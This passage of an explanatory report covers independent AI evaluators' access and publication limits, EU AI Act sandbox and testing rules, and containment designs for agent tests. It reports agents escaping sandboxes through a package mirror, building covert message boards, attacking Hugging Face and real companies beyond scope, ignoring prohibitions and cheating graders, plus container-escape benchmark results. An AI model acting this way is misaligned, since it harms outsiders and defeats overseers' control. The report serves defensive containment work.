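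The evaluators said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That is a good reason to keep most of the 61 pages private, since a detailed account of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them, but it doesn't justify hiding the existence of redactions. For example, OpenAI could have let the evaluators say that it had removed two passages about an unfixed flaw, without revealing anything about the flaw.

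The physical restrictions seem easier to justify, because two people still found new weaknesses in three weeks despite the escorts and company devices. It is unknown whether employees would have told them more without an escort present.

### Secrets and independence

Developers worry that an evaluator working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* attributes this concern to unnamed sources and reports no case of it happening. The concern is still reasonable because few organisations do this work, and they often work for competing developers. METR, for example, agreed in September to investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents and in November became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

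Evaluators also have a strong case for deep access. Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because its causes arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's own account supports this, attributing the agents' habit of probing their surroundings to training. But training methods are among the things developers most want to hide from competitors, so developers and evaluators often disagree about access to the same information.

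OpenAI's contracts with outside evaluators define confidential information broadly. The excerpts it published in 2025 cover an unreleased model's outputs and any work an evaluator produces by using the model. They also require OpenAI's written approval before publication. Under these terms, an evaluator who saw an unreleased model attack a server would need permission to disclose it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the company's current models.

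METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. Approval by communications staff is harder to justify on security grounds than a check for secrets by a lawyer or engineer, because communications staff also look after the company's reputation.

A developer may influence a report without editing it, because evaluators want to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost." METR's experience gives this some support. In early 2026, it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement as reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says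 that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commenting on the report cites a footnote in which METR says that companies could leave the process silently and that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it published anything false. But readers might well have wanted to know which company was doing worst. The Hugging Face review also says that its writers worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

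Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators more freedom in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence." Two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the full text and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood were not free to disclose whether there were major redactions.

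More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The last demand became more pressing in October, when OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public statements don't settle it. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may get less help from the people who know where the problems are.

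### The terms OpenAI offered in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the new terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

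OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet. It said that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but other critics have also objected to the limits on access.

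The rules on publication are better. TheZvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

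### Which limits protect secrets without controlling the findings

Rules against copying code or taking devices home prevent the leaks that developers fear and leave evaluators free to reach their own conclusions, because they apply equally to favourable and damning reports. But when evaluators use a developer's devices, the developer may be able to see what they search for, and so learn which problem they are investigating or what their private tests contain.

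Some tests can avoid this through secure computation, which calculates a result from two parties' data without either seeing the other's. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes its use on a confidential biosecurity benchmark, where the computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind staff who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Secure computation suits a fixed set of questions, but it can't replace reading a developer's code or interviewing its engineers.

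Escorts make sense when an evaluator is handling sensitive code, but they are a bad idea in interviews because an engineer may not criticise the company in front of a colleague. A list of approved interviewees causes a similar problem, since a developer that chooses who is interviewed can influence the findings without editing the report. Apollo's rule on confirmation is a partial remedy that keeps rumours out of published reports, but asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal which employee made it.

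Reuters reports that developers have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to individuals, it would protect secrets with little downside. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between investigating Anthropic's incidents and assessing OpenAI. An organisation-wide rule could also leave an evaluator dependent on a single developer.

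Redactions are sometimes necessary, but evaluators should be free to say that a report has been redacted and whether the redactions matter. They can do this without revealing secrets. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a member of its staff, listed what had been removed: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of these redactions had affected METR's conclusions. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state who the auditor is, what access they had and who reviewed the text. In the OpenAI pilot, a statement like Sato's would have helped readers judge the public summary without seeing the other pages.

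Limits on reporting about unreleased models are harder to assess. A developer can reasonably keep an upcoming product secret for a few months, and delaying publication until a fixed date would allow that. But according to TheZvi, Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models may never be released to the public. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these internal models.

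## Personal data in official AI sandboxes: the EU rules

Contracts govern what outside evaluators may see and publish at OpenAI or Anthropic. If a test uses personal data, such as patients' records, the law also limits what testers may do with it. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for tests that a public authority supervises in programmes called AI regulatory sandboxes.

Under the current text of the Act, as given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a developer and an authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a new system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority gives guidance, supervises the work and writes a report at the end. A developer who only needs advice on the rules can take part without an isolated computer, and a company can run thousands of computing sandboxes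 without involving any authority.

A regulatory sandbox that involves personal data often needs a computing sandbox too. The Act requires an isolated environment for reused personal data. Without one, an agent that reads a patient's file could paste part of it into a web search. The European Commission adopted detailed sandbox rules on 10 November 2026. Their preamble, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen*, encourages authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer developers to it but does not oblige them to, so developers may have to build the isolated environment themselves.

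### Deadlines after the 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as strict requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It also gave member states an extra year to open their sandboxes.

| Date | What applies |
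|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on regulatory sandboxes and real-world tests |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working sandbox, alone or with others |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* confirms that the new testing provisions have applied since August 2026. A developer can therefore run a real-world test now but may have to wait for a sandbox. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the Commission, may also open its own sandbox. That sandbox could admit a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model.

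### Reusing old records under Article 59

Suppose a hospital collected five years of emergency records to treat patients, and a developer wants to use them to train and test a triage model, which ranks new arrivals by how urgently they need care. EU data protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for a new purpose and gives health data extra protection. Article 59 of the AI Act makes such reuse possible inside a regulatory sandbox. The European Commission's *Recital 140* explains that the Act provides the legal basis, while the developer's other data protection duties and the patients' rights remain in force.

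A project must meet all the conditions in the European Commission's *Article 59*. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration. A private company can qualify. The triage model fits under health, but a model that predicted which patients would pay for a private room would not.

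The records must also be necessary for meeting one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the model can meet this condition. If the developer could meet the requirement effectively with anonymised data, synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones) or other non-personal data, it must use that instead. Replacing names with codes doesn't make the records anonymous while the hospital can still link the codes to patients.

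The developer could use synthetic records to check that the software runs and real ones to measure its accuracy. Synthetic records might leave out rare cases, such as a heart attack with unusual symptoms, where a triage error could kill someone. But the Act doesn't define how poor the alternatives must be to justify using real records, and a developer with access to them has little reason to look hard for a substitute. An authority could reasonably ask to see results on synthetic data first.

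The developer must also keep the records in a separate, isolated and protected environment under its own control, which only authorised people can enter. If the model ran on another company's servers, the developer would have to show that those servers were part of the protected environment. Article 59 sets no technical standard for isolation and doesn't require anyone to test it. An authority would be wise to do its own check, because Anthropic believed its hacking tests were offline when they weren't.

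The developer must watch for high risks to patients' rights and be able to reduce them quickly or stop the processing. It may share the original records only as data protection law allows, and may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it. So the hospital might be allowed to send a patient's record to a specialist, but the developer couldn't send the model's urgency score for that patient. The developer could still publish overall accuracy figures that identify nobody.

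The processing must not lead to any measure or decision affecting the people in the records, or reduce their data protection rights. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), calls this condition "particularly challenging". The condition rightly prevents a hospital from moving a patient down a waiting list because of an experimental score. Read literally, it could also prevent the hospital from calling back a former patient if the model flagged a serious illness that doctors had missed, since the call would be a measure affecting that patient. The hospital and the authority supervising the sandbox should agree in the sandbox plan how to handle such a discovery.

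The developer must keep logs of the processing for as long as it takes part in the sandbox, unless another law sets a different period. That period may be too short for investigators. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August, and a developer whose sandbox had closed in March might have deleted its logs by then.

Under Article 59, developers must delete personal data once their participation in the sandbox ends or the retention period runs out. The Act's rule on sensitive data used to detect bias adds "whichever comes first", but Article 59 does not, so a developer might argue for the later date. Article 59 also has no specific rule for the trained model. If the model has memorised parts of the records, deleting the files leaves those parts in the model, so the developer would need to check whether it can reproduce patients' details before taking it out of the sandbox.

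The remaining conditions require the developer to document how and why it trained and tested the system, and the authority to publish a short summary of the project on its website, except for sensitive operational details about police, border or asylum work. Police projects also need a specific law as their basis. Any national or EU law that forbids the reuse of particular data still applies, so a project could meet every condition in Article 59 and still be unlawful.

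### Testing on new patients under Articles 60 and 61

A model that performs well on old records may fail in a crowded emergency department, so the developer will eventually want to test it on new patients. Article 60 allows such tests in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. They can also take place within a sandbox, whose plan then includes the plan for the real-world test. The developer should keep the work on old records separate from the live test, because Article 59 forbids decisions affecting the people in those records, whereas a live test may influence a patient's care.

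According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the developer first submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules, and registers the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires express permission. An understaffed authority could therefore let a test begin without examining the plan.

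Article 60 allows a test to last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The developer can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test, and the authority can demand information and inspect without warning. The developer must report any serious incident and either reduce the danger at once or suspend the test.

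Patients must give informed consent before they take part, whereas Article 59 doesn't require consent to reuse their old records. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 61*, they must get clear and concise information about the test's purpose, conditions and duration, and any inconvenience it may cause. They may refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61* explains. In the triage test, patients who refuse must therefore get the same care through the ordinary process. Patients who withdraw can also ask for their personal data to be permanently deleted.

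Consent protects patients but can distort the results, because the people who most need triage are often the least able to agree to a test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 arrivals are critically ill and only 10 of these can and do consent, along with 570 of the other 950. Then critical cases make up

10 ÷ 580 ≈ 1.7%

of the test, compared with 5% of all arrivals. The figures are invented, but the problem is real, since a model could do well in such a test and still be unsafe for the patients it hardly saw. The old records don't have this gap, which strengthens the case for using both kinds of test.

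Finally, staff must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. In an emergency department, this is of little use unless it happens quickly, because a nurse can correct a low urgency score in seconds but can't undo a six-hour wait. A cautious developer would first have the model score patients without showing nurses the scores, then compare the scores with the nurses' decisions. That avoids harm from bad scores, but it doesn't test whether nurses would trust the scores too much.

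The amendments also added Article 60a, under which member states may allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. National rules for these tests must adopt most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, oversight and the time limit, but they need not require reversibility. This may be because nobody can undo the movement of a robot arm. The national rules must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and they need a substitute for reversibility, such as an emergency stop.

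### Firms that treat participation as approval

Participants can ask the authority for written proof of the activities they have successfully carried out. According to the preamble in Europalov, taking part in a sandbox or leaving it does not amount to approval or create a presumption that the system complies with the Act, although a sales brochure could easily present the proof as a certificate. The triage developer would still have to go through the ordinary conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. Assessors must take the proof and the exit report into account in the developer's favour, but only to speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent.

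The exit report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority explicitly agree. A developer with an unfavourable report could therefore mislead buyers by keeping it private while truthfully advertising that it had tested its product under public supervision. A hospital considering the product should ask for the full report and treat a refusal as a warning.

A firm might also use a sandbox to avoid ordinary duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that uneven resources could lead developers to choose countries with less strict sandboxes. The November rules, adopted after that warning, set common selection criteria and templates, which are meant to prevent this. They should make it harder to find a country with lower formal standards, but they don't ensure that every authority has enough staff to check what developers do.

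### Supervision, fines and liability

Article 57 lets the authority stop a test or end a firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, if no effective measure can reduce a significant risk. Data protection authorities must be involved when a project uses personal data. The power to stop a test is useful only if the authority learns about the problem in time. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, so an authority relying on monthly meetings would have found out far too late. In practice, the authority would depend on the developer's own monitoring.

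The authority must also protect people from harm while using its discretion to support innovation, and these aims can conflict. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 article, identifies three challenges for the programmes: capacity, coordination and attractiveness to developers. An authority that wants to attract applicants may hesitate to suspend one of them.

The Act protects participants from administrative fines for breaching it if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for the law in question actively supervised the system and gave guidance on complying with that law. The triage developer would therefore have good reason to involve the data protection authority from the start.

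Developers who are protected from fines can still be liable for damage to others. Patients whose records leaked could seek compensation under ordinary liability law, and so could an outside company attacked by an agent that broke out of an official sandbox. This gives developers a reason to contain their systems properly, though a patient may struggle to prove where a leak came from or put a monetary value on the harm.

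### Little evidence of effect so far

Some official sandboxes existed before the AI Act required them. Data protection authorities in France, Norway and Denmark have run programmes for products that process personal data. Participants got advice but no exemption from the law, which is why the French authority avoids the term "regulatory sandbox". These programmes show that an authority can help developers without relaxing the rules, but they are not evidence of whether Article 59's conditions for reusing data work.

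Spain created a pilot sandbox for the AI Act by royal decree in November 2023, before the Act became law, and has since published guidance based on it. The guidance may help companies comply, but it does not show whether the pilot prevented leaks or made products safer. To find that out, researchers would have to compare participants with similar firms outside the programme. Even that comparison could mislead, because authorities may favour firms with mature proposals, and those firms would probably have done better anyway.

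The Act requires authorities to report annually on incidents as well as results, and to make at least a summary public. An authority's first report is due one year after its sandbox opens, so a country that opens one on the last permitted day won't have to report until August 2028. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives are also meant to evaluate what the sandboxes have achieved, possibly through an independent body.

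## Isolation, network limits and data controls compared

The EU's rules require an isolated environment for reused personal data but set no technical standard for it, so developers have to choose the safeguards themselves. Many of these safeguards are forms of containment, which Anthropic describes as limiting what an agent can do instead of supervising what it does. UK AISI and OpenAI have each published a containment design.

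UK AISI's toolkit has separate versions for Docker containers, larger simulated networks on Kubernetes, and virtual machines. Its guidelines help a senior person responsible for the test and a technical lead choose the right level of isolation for each evaluation. The institute's Engineering Playbook, a 2026 guide to its testing infrastructure, follows the same principle, which UK AISI describes as "matching containment to the risk of the work." This keeps simple tests cheap to run, but a test will have too little isolation if the risk is underestimated. In July 2026 the institute ran its agents in virtual machines with an open internet connection because it had accepted that risk for earlier models.

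OpenAI designed its rebuilt research environment on the assumption that agents may take over a sandbox, a supporting service or even a whole machine. All research gets a minimum level of protection. High-risk code must also run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, with no route to the live internet, either directly or through another system. OpenAI's August report describes some of these changes as unfinished and gives no results from attacks on the new environment, so the main evidence for the design is what happened before the rebuild.

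The table applies each safeguard to the earlier cases. "I" marks a judgement by an organisation that investigated the case, and "A" marks the author's inference from the published facts.

| Safeguard | Would probably have prevented | Would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines instead of containers | Takeover of a machine running OpenAI's package mirror on 19 July (A) | UK AISI's July incident (I) |
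| Outbound traffic blocked by default | Anthropic's incidents at Irregular (I) | Break-in at Hugging Face (I) |
| Second network barrier | Break-in at Hugging Face, if the barrier also covered the mirror (A) | Message board on the mirror (A) |
| Saved web pages | False murder tip in Philadelphia (A) | Use of test answers already in the saved pages (A) |
| Shared services removed | Message board on the mirror (A) | Agents' contact through GitHub in UK AISI's test (A) |
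| Separate, short-lived credentials | First notes on the mirror, if the credentials were read-only (A) | Use of other people's exposed Hugging Face tokens (A) |
| Synthetic data | Exposure of real data in files that OpenAI's agents uploaded (A) | Theft of Hugging Face's data (A) |
| Neutral names | OpenClaw's discovery of an employee's name (A) | OpenClaw's discovery of the cloud provider (A) |
| Deletion after use | Reuse on 19 July of a key left on the mirror (A) | False murder tip (A) |
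| Reserved domain names | Opus 4.7's attack on a real company (A) | Mythos 5's malicious package (A) |
| Solvable tasks | Many attempts to cheat on ExploitGym (A) | Some of the misconduct in UK AISI's test (I) |
| Truthful statement of scope | Anthropic's July disclosures, at least in part (I) | Attacks by agents that knew Hugging Face was out of bounds (A) |

None of these safeguards would have kept the private forum group away from Mythos Preview. Preventing that access would have required better control over who could use the model.

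### Virtual machines and container escapes

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models could break out of containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, has 18 tasks, each with a deliberate weakness. Every container runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no damage. The researchers told the models to escape and gave each model five attempts at each task, or about 90 in all.

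In the original tests, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Neither completed any task at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

Within two months of publication, the researchers had newer models to test. Claude Mythos Preview completed every task at least once. It failed in 14 attempts, which implies that it succeeded in 76 of 90, or 84%. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent had crashed it. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 64% to 67% of attempts. Some of this improvement may come from letting the newer models process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, 40 times the original limit.

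The 84% success rate was measured on containers to which the researchers had added known weaknesses. A correctly configured container with up-to-date software should have none of these weaknesses, so the rate doesn't predict how often agents would escape from ordinary containers. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a post about the original results, reports that every escape used a vulnerability that was already public. But the benchmark included only public vulnerabilities, so it didn't test whether models could find new ones. OpenAI's agents did find new ones in the package mirror.

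Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. This setup would probably have limited the damage on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from one of the mirror's containers to the machine running it. If that container had been in its own virtual machine, the flaw would have given them access only to the virtual machine's kernel.

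A virtual machine needs careful configuration too. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues found that models had used default login details to get from the container into the surrounding virtual machine, so the researchers replaced those details. The benchmark doesn't measure escapes from virtual machines, so its results don't show how much harder these are than container escapes.

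In UK AISI's July incident, the agents already ran in virtual machines and didn't break out, so stronger host isolation would have made no difference. Virtual machines usually need more memory and start more slowly than containers, which matters when a company runs thousands of tests. They reduce realism only slightly, because plenty of ordinary software runs in them.

### Blocking outbound traffic by default

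A firewall that blocks outbound traffic by default allows only connections on an allow-list. This is safer than listing forbidden sites because nobody has to predict where an agent might go. OpenAI initially blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes on 20 July. Its new design permits only a small set of approved destinations.

Anthropic believes a working network block would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Blocking was not enough at OpenAI, where agents got out through the package mirror, so testers also have to check what each approved destination can contact.

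How much an allowlist interferes with a test depends on how well testers know what the task needs. If they leave out a necessary site, a solvable task may become impossible, and the AI may respond with more of the probing that the block is meant to contain.

### A second barrier outside the sandbox

OpenAI's design has one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster, so an agent that takes over its sandbox still has to get past the outer controls. OpenAI's earlier controls blocked one such agent on 9 July, but it went through the mirror instead. The outer controls therefore have to cover supporting services as well as sandboxes.

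Two barriers also protect against mistakes, provided they are independent. Suppose each barrier is wrongly configured in one test out of 100. The chance that both are wrong is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

If an engineer copies the same wrong setting into both barriers, the chance that both fail stays at about one in 100. These figures are invented, but at Irregular a single misunderstanding left the test ranges open, and apparently no separate control blocked the connection. Ideally, different people should configure and test the two barriers.

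Agents must also be unable to change the barriers. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI changed theirs by creating new network connections. OpenAI is adding controls to stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

An outer barrier would not have prevented the message board, because the agents and the mirror were on the same internal network. Testers would have had to restrict traffic inside that network too. A second barrier has little effect on what the agent can do in the test, but it gives engineers another system to maintain and makes a failed connection harder to diagnose.

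### Saved pages instead of the live web

In OpenAI's new environment, high-risk tests that need web material may use only a cached service, which supplies stored copies of pages. Other research may use the service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

OpenAI already had a web cache in May, and agents used it to publish material on Hugging Face. A safer cache would accept only requests to read stored pages. If a cache forwards requests for missing pages to the live web, an agent can send data out by including it in the web address it requests.

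With stored pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 could have read the Philadelphia police page but not sent the false tip. The model attacking the Medicare portal would have had no live server to attack. Stored pages have the same drawbacks as any copied website, and they don't prevent cheating if they contain the answers.

### Removing shared services and limiting credentials

OpenAI first tried to repair the package mirror, but agents soon built another message board on it by storing messages in folder names. Between 26 June and 13 July, the agents exploited at least three flaws in the mirror that OpenAI describes as previously unknown.

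This is strong evidence that patching wasn't enough. A package mirror is a complex program that handles many file formats and fetches material from outside, so it gives agents many places to look for flaws. OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from the research environment. If it had done so before July, agents would have lost both their main route to the internet and their meeting place. But removing a shared service inside the sandbox doesn't stop agents from meeting elsewhere, as UK AISI's agents did on GitHub. Without the mirror, agents also can't install software as they need it unless testers provide another source.

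If a service has to remain available, each run should have its own credential with only the permissions it needs. A separate read-only credential for each run would have blocked the normal way of leaving notes on OpenAI's mirror. It would also have let staff trace a request to a run and cut off that run without affecting others.

Separate credentials might not have stopped the agents from becoming administrators in June, because the agents exploited a flaw in how the mirror renewed access, and they might have been able to do that just as well with a separate credential. OpenAI's own credentials also would not have mattered when agents used tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in public.

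Short lifetimes make stolen credentials less useful, but some runs last for days. For those runs, testers can issue a credential that lasts the whole time, which gives a thief longer to use it, or renew a short-lived one, which adds a renewal system that agents might attack. Testers can also keep the credential out of the sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a set-up in which signing in to Claude from inside the sandbox creates a session token that stays on the host machine. An agent can't copy that token, but a service that adds it to requests must still limit which requests it accepts, as UK AISI learned from OpenClaw.

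### Synthetic data, neutral names and deletion

If a test uses synthetic data instead of real patient records, an agent has no real patient's record to leak. Synthetic data wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from uploading a photo and a workbook to outside services, but it would have ensured that the files contained no real person's data. It doesn't protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, whose data was real. It can also make a test less accurate by leaving out rare cases.

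Neutral names have fewer drawbacks. An invented username would have hidden the UK AISI employee's identity from OpenClaw without looking unusual. Testers can also use generic names for servers and models, although a machine full of labels such as "server1" and "model2" may look like a test. Neutral names don't hide technical details such as the hardware.

Deletion has to cover shared services as well as the sandbox. If OpenAI had replaced the mirror's signing key and wiped its storage after 13 July, agents could not have reused the stolen key six days later. Regular wiping might also have removed the first notes before other agents found them, but it wouldn't have stopped the July agents, many of which ran at the same time.

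After a run, testers can delete the sandbox and its credentials but should keep the transcript in restricted storage, because Anthropic needed months-old transcripts to find its incidents. The transcript may contain secrets, so someone has to decide who can read it and for how long.

### Domain names for fictional targets

Internet standards reserve domain endings such as .test and .example so that nobody can register them on the public internet. If Irregular had given its fictional company an address with one of these endings and a name that matched no real website, Opus 4.7 would have had no real company to mistake for its target.

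These endings are an obvious sign of a test. A tester who wants a normal-looking address can register an ordinary domain and keep control of it for as long as anyone uses the scenario. The range's own DNS can then direct the name to the simulated company, while the public address leads nowhere. Each name costs a little money, and the method fails if someone forgets to renew the registration.

Testers would have to check the names of packages, projects and people as well as domain names. Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI under a name that nobody had registered, and the UK AISI agent found a real project through a keyword from its range. Testers can't reserve every word in a scenario, so controlled names work best alongside a closed network.

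### Solvable tasks and truthful instructions

Marchand and colleagues wrote a reference solution for each of their 18 tasks and gave the model that solution when running the task. This confirmed that the tasks were solvable and that the testing software worked. UK AISI is adding similar checks after some of its July prompts wrongly implied that agents had to go beyond the permitted scope.

Reference solutions are harder to provide for a test of skills that no expert has yet demonstrated. OpenAI could remove the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved, but this would change the score. A model that solves 350 tasks scores

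350/898 ≈ 39%

on the full test and

350/700 = 50%

on the rest. Some of the 198 tasks may also be possible for a future model, so removing them could hide an important improvement. Testers could keep such tasks but let agents end them without penalty. When Anthropic offered its research model this option in a replay, the model stopped every time.

At OpenAI, solvable tasks would have reduced the pressure to cheat but would not have stopped every attack, since some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they could solve the task properly.

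A truthful prompt specifies which systems are in scope, whether the internet is available and what the agent may do there. Anthropic thought in July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated the scope. Its later experiments support this for Opus 4.7. This is more doubtful for Mythos 5, which sometimes ignored an explicit prohibition in UK AISI's replays. Some of OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face even though they knew it was out of bounds.

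Clear limits barely reduce realism, because professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, normally work within an agreed scope. The difficulty is keeping the prompt accurate. Testers should check the actual connections before each run, since telling a model it has no internet access can do harm if the network is open.

### A test that needs ten packages

Suppose an agent has to find a flaw in a program on a simulated server, and needs ten Python packages but no live web pages. Open internet access would provide the packages but also let the agent contact anyone. An allow-list containing only PyPI is narrower, but Mythos 5 published its malicious package on PyPI, so the firewall would also have to allow downloads and block uploads. An ordinary package mirror keeps the agent off PyPI, but the agent could attack the mirror itself.

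A simpler solution is to install the packages before the test:

1. On a separate machine, the tester downloads fixed versions of the ten packages and everything they depend on. If each needs four others and there is no overlap, that makes 10 + 10 × 4 = 50 packages.
2. The tester scans all 50 for malware and installs them in the template for the sandbox, using an invented username. The agent then needs no package server and no credential for one.
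3. The agent's container and the simulated server run in virtual machines on a private network. The control program and the model stay outside, and commands enter through the virtual machine software. The private network has no connection to the internet, and a separate firewall blocks all outbound traffic from the host machine's test network.
4. The tester runs a reference solution inside the closed environment. If a 51st package is missing, the solution fails and the tester can add it before an agent gets stuck.
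5. The tester tries to reach outside systems from both machines, and treats any success as a fault.
6. The prompt names the simulated server as the only target, says that the ten packages are installed and that there is no internet access, and lets the agent stop if something is missing.
7. After the run, the tester saves the transcript and deletes both virtual machines.

In this set-up, the agent could still attack the virtual machine software or the control program, but it has no package mirror to exploit, no outside credential to steal and no real website to mistake for the target.

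The main drawback of giving the agent a prepared collection of tools instead of internet access is that the test can't show whether it would have chosen different ones. If that matters, the tester can supply a larger collection, perhaps 1,000 packages on a read-only disk. The collection will also go out of date and need rebuilding. UK AISI gave its agents internet access in July partly so that they could download tools, and a prepared collection could have met much of that need.

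### When a test needs the live internet

The strongest objection to strict isolation is that it may make a dangerous model look safe. Real attackers search for documentation, download unfamiliar tools and use outside servers. If a model fails a test only because it can't do the same, its developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

Much of a cyber test's realism comes from what is inside the range. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved away from public capture-the-flag tasks because they were too simple and didn't represent defenders' monitoring well. The institute's own ranges have several operating systems, realistic networks and defensive tools. Testers can put all of these on a closed network, along with saved documentation and a software collection.

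Open network access can also make a test less accurate. Agents have looked up solutions to Cybench online, and OpenAI's agents spent much of their effort on fooling a grader. High scores earned this way are weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, so isolation sometimes improves accuracy.

Closed tests measure some abilities poorly, such as opening accounts with real providers or persuading strangers to run code. These abilities are also the most likely to harm outsiders, who haven't agreed to take part. Testers can simulate the providers and pay volunteers to play the strangers. The results will be less certain, but this is better than letting an agent deceive a real software maintainer.

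UK AISI now says that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default." OpenAI is stricter. It bans live internet access for high-risk work and allows it case by case for other research. OpenAI's rule is better for hacking tests without misuse classifiers, because a single mistaken approval could put many outsiders at risk. UK AISI's approach suits lower-risk tests, such as measuring how well an agent finds current information.

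Case-by-case approval of internet access can easily become routine. A useful justification would therefore state which sites the agent needs, what it may send to them and why saved pages won't do. It would apply only to the models it names, so testers would have to decide again when they get a more capable one.

Testers can also estimate how much realism they lose by using saved web pages. They could give a released model, with its usual safeguards, the same harmless research tasks on live and saved pages. If it solved 46% with live pages and 40% with saved ones, they could allow for a gap of about six percentage points when judging similar offline results. The gap could be larger for a newer model that makes better use of the live web.

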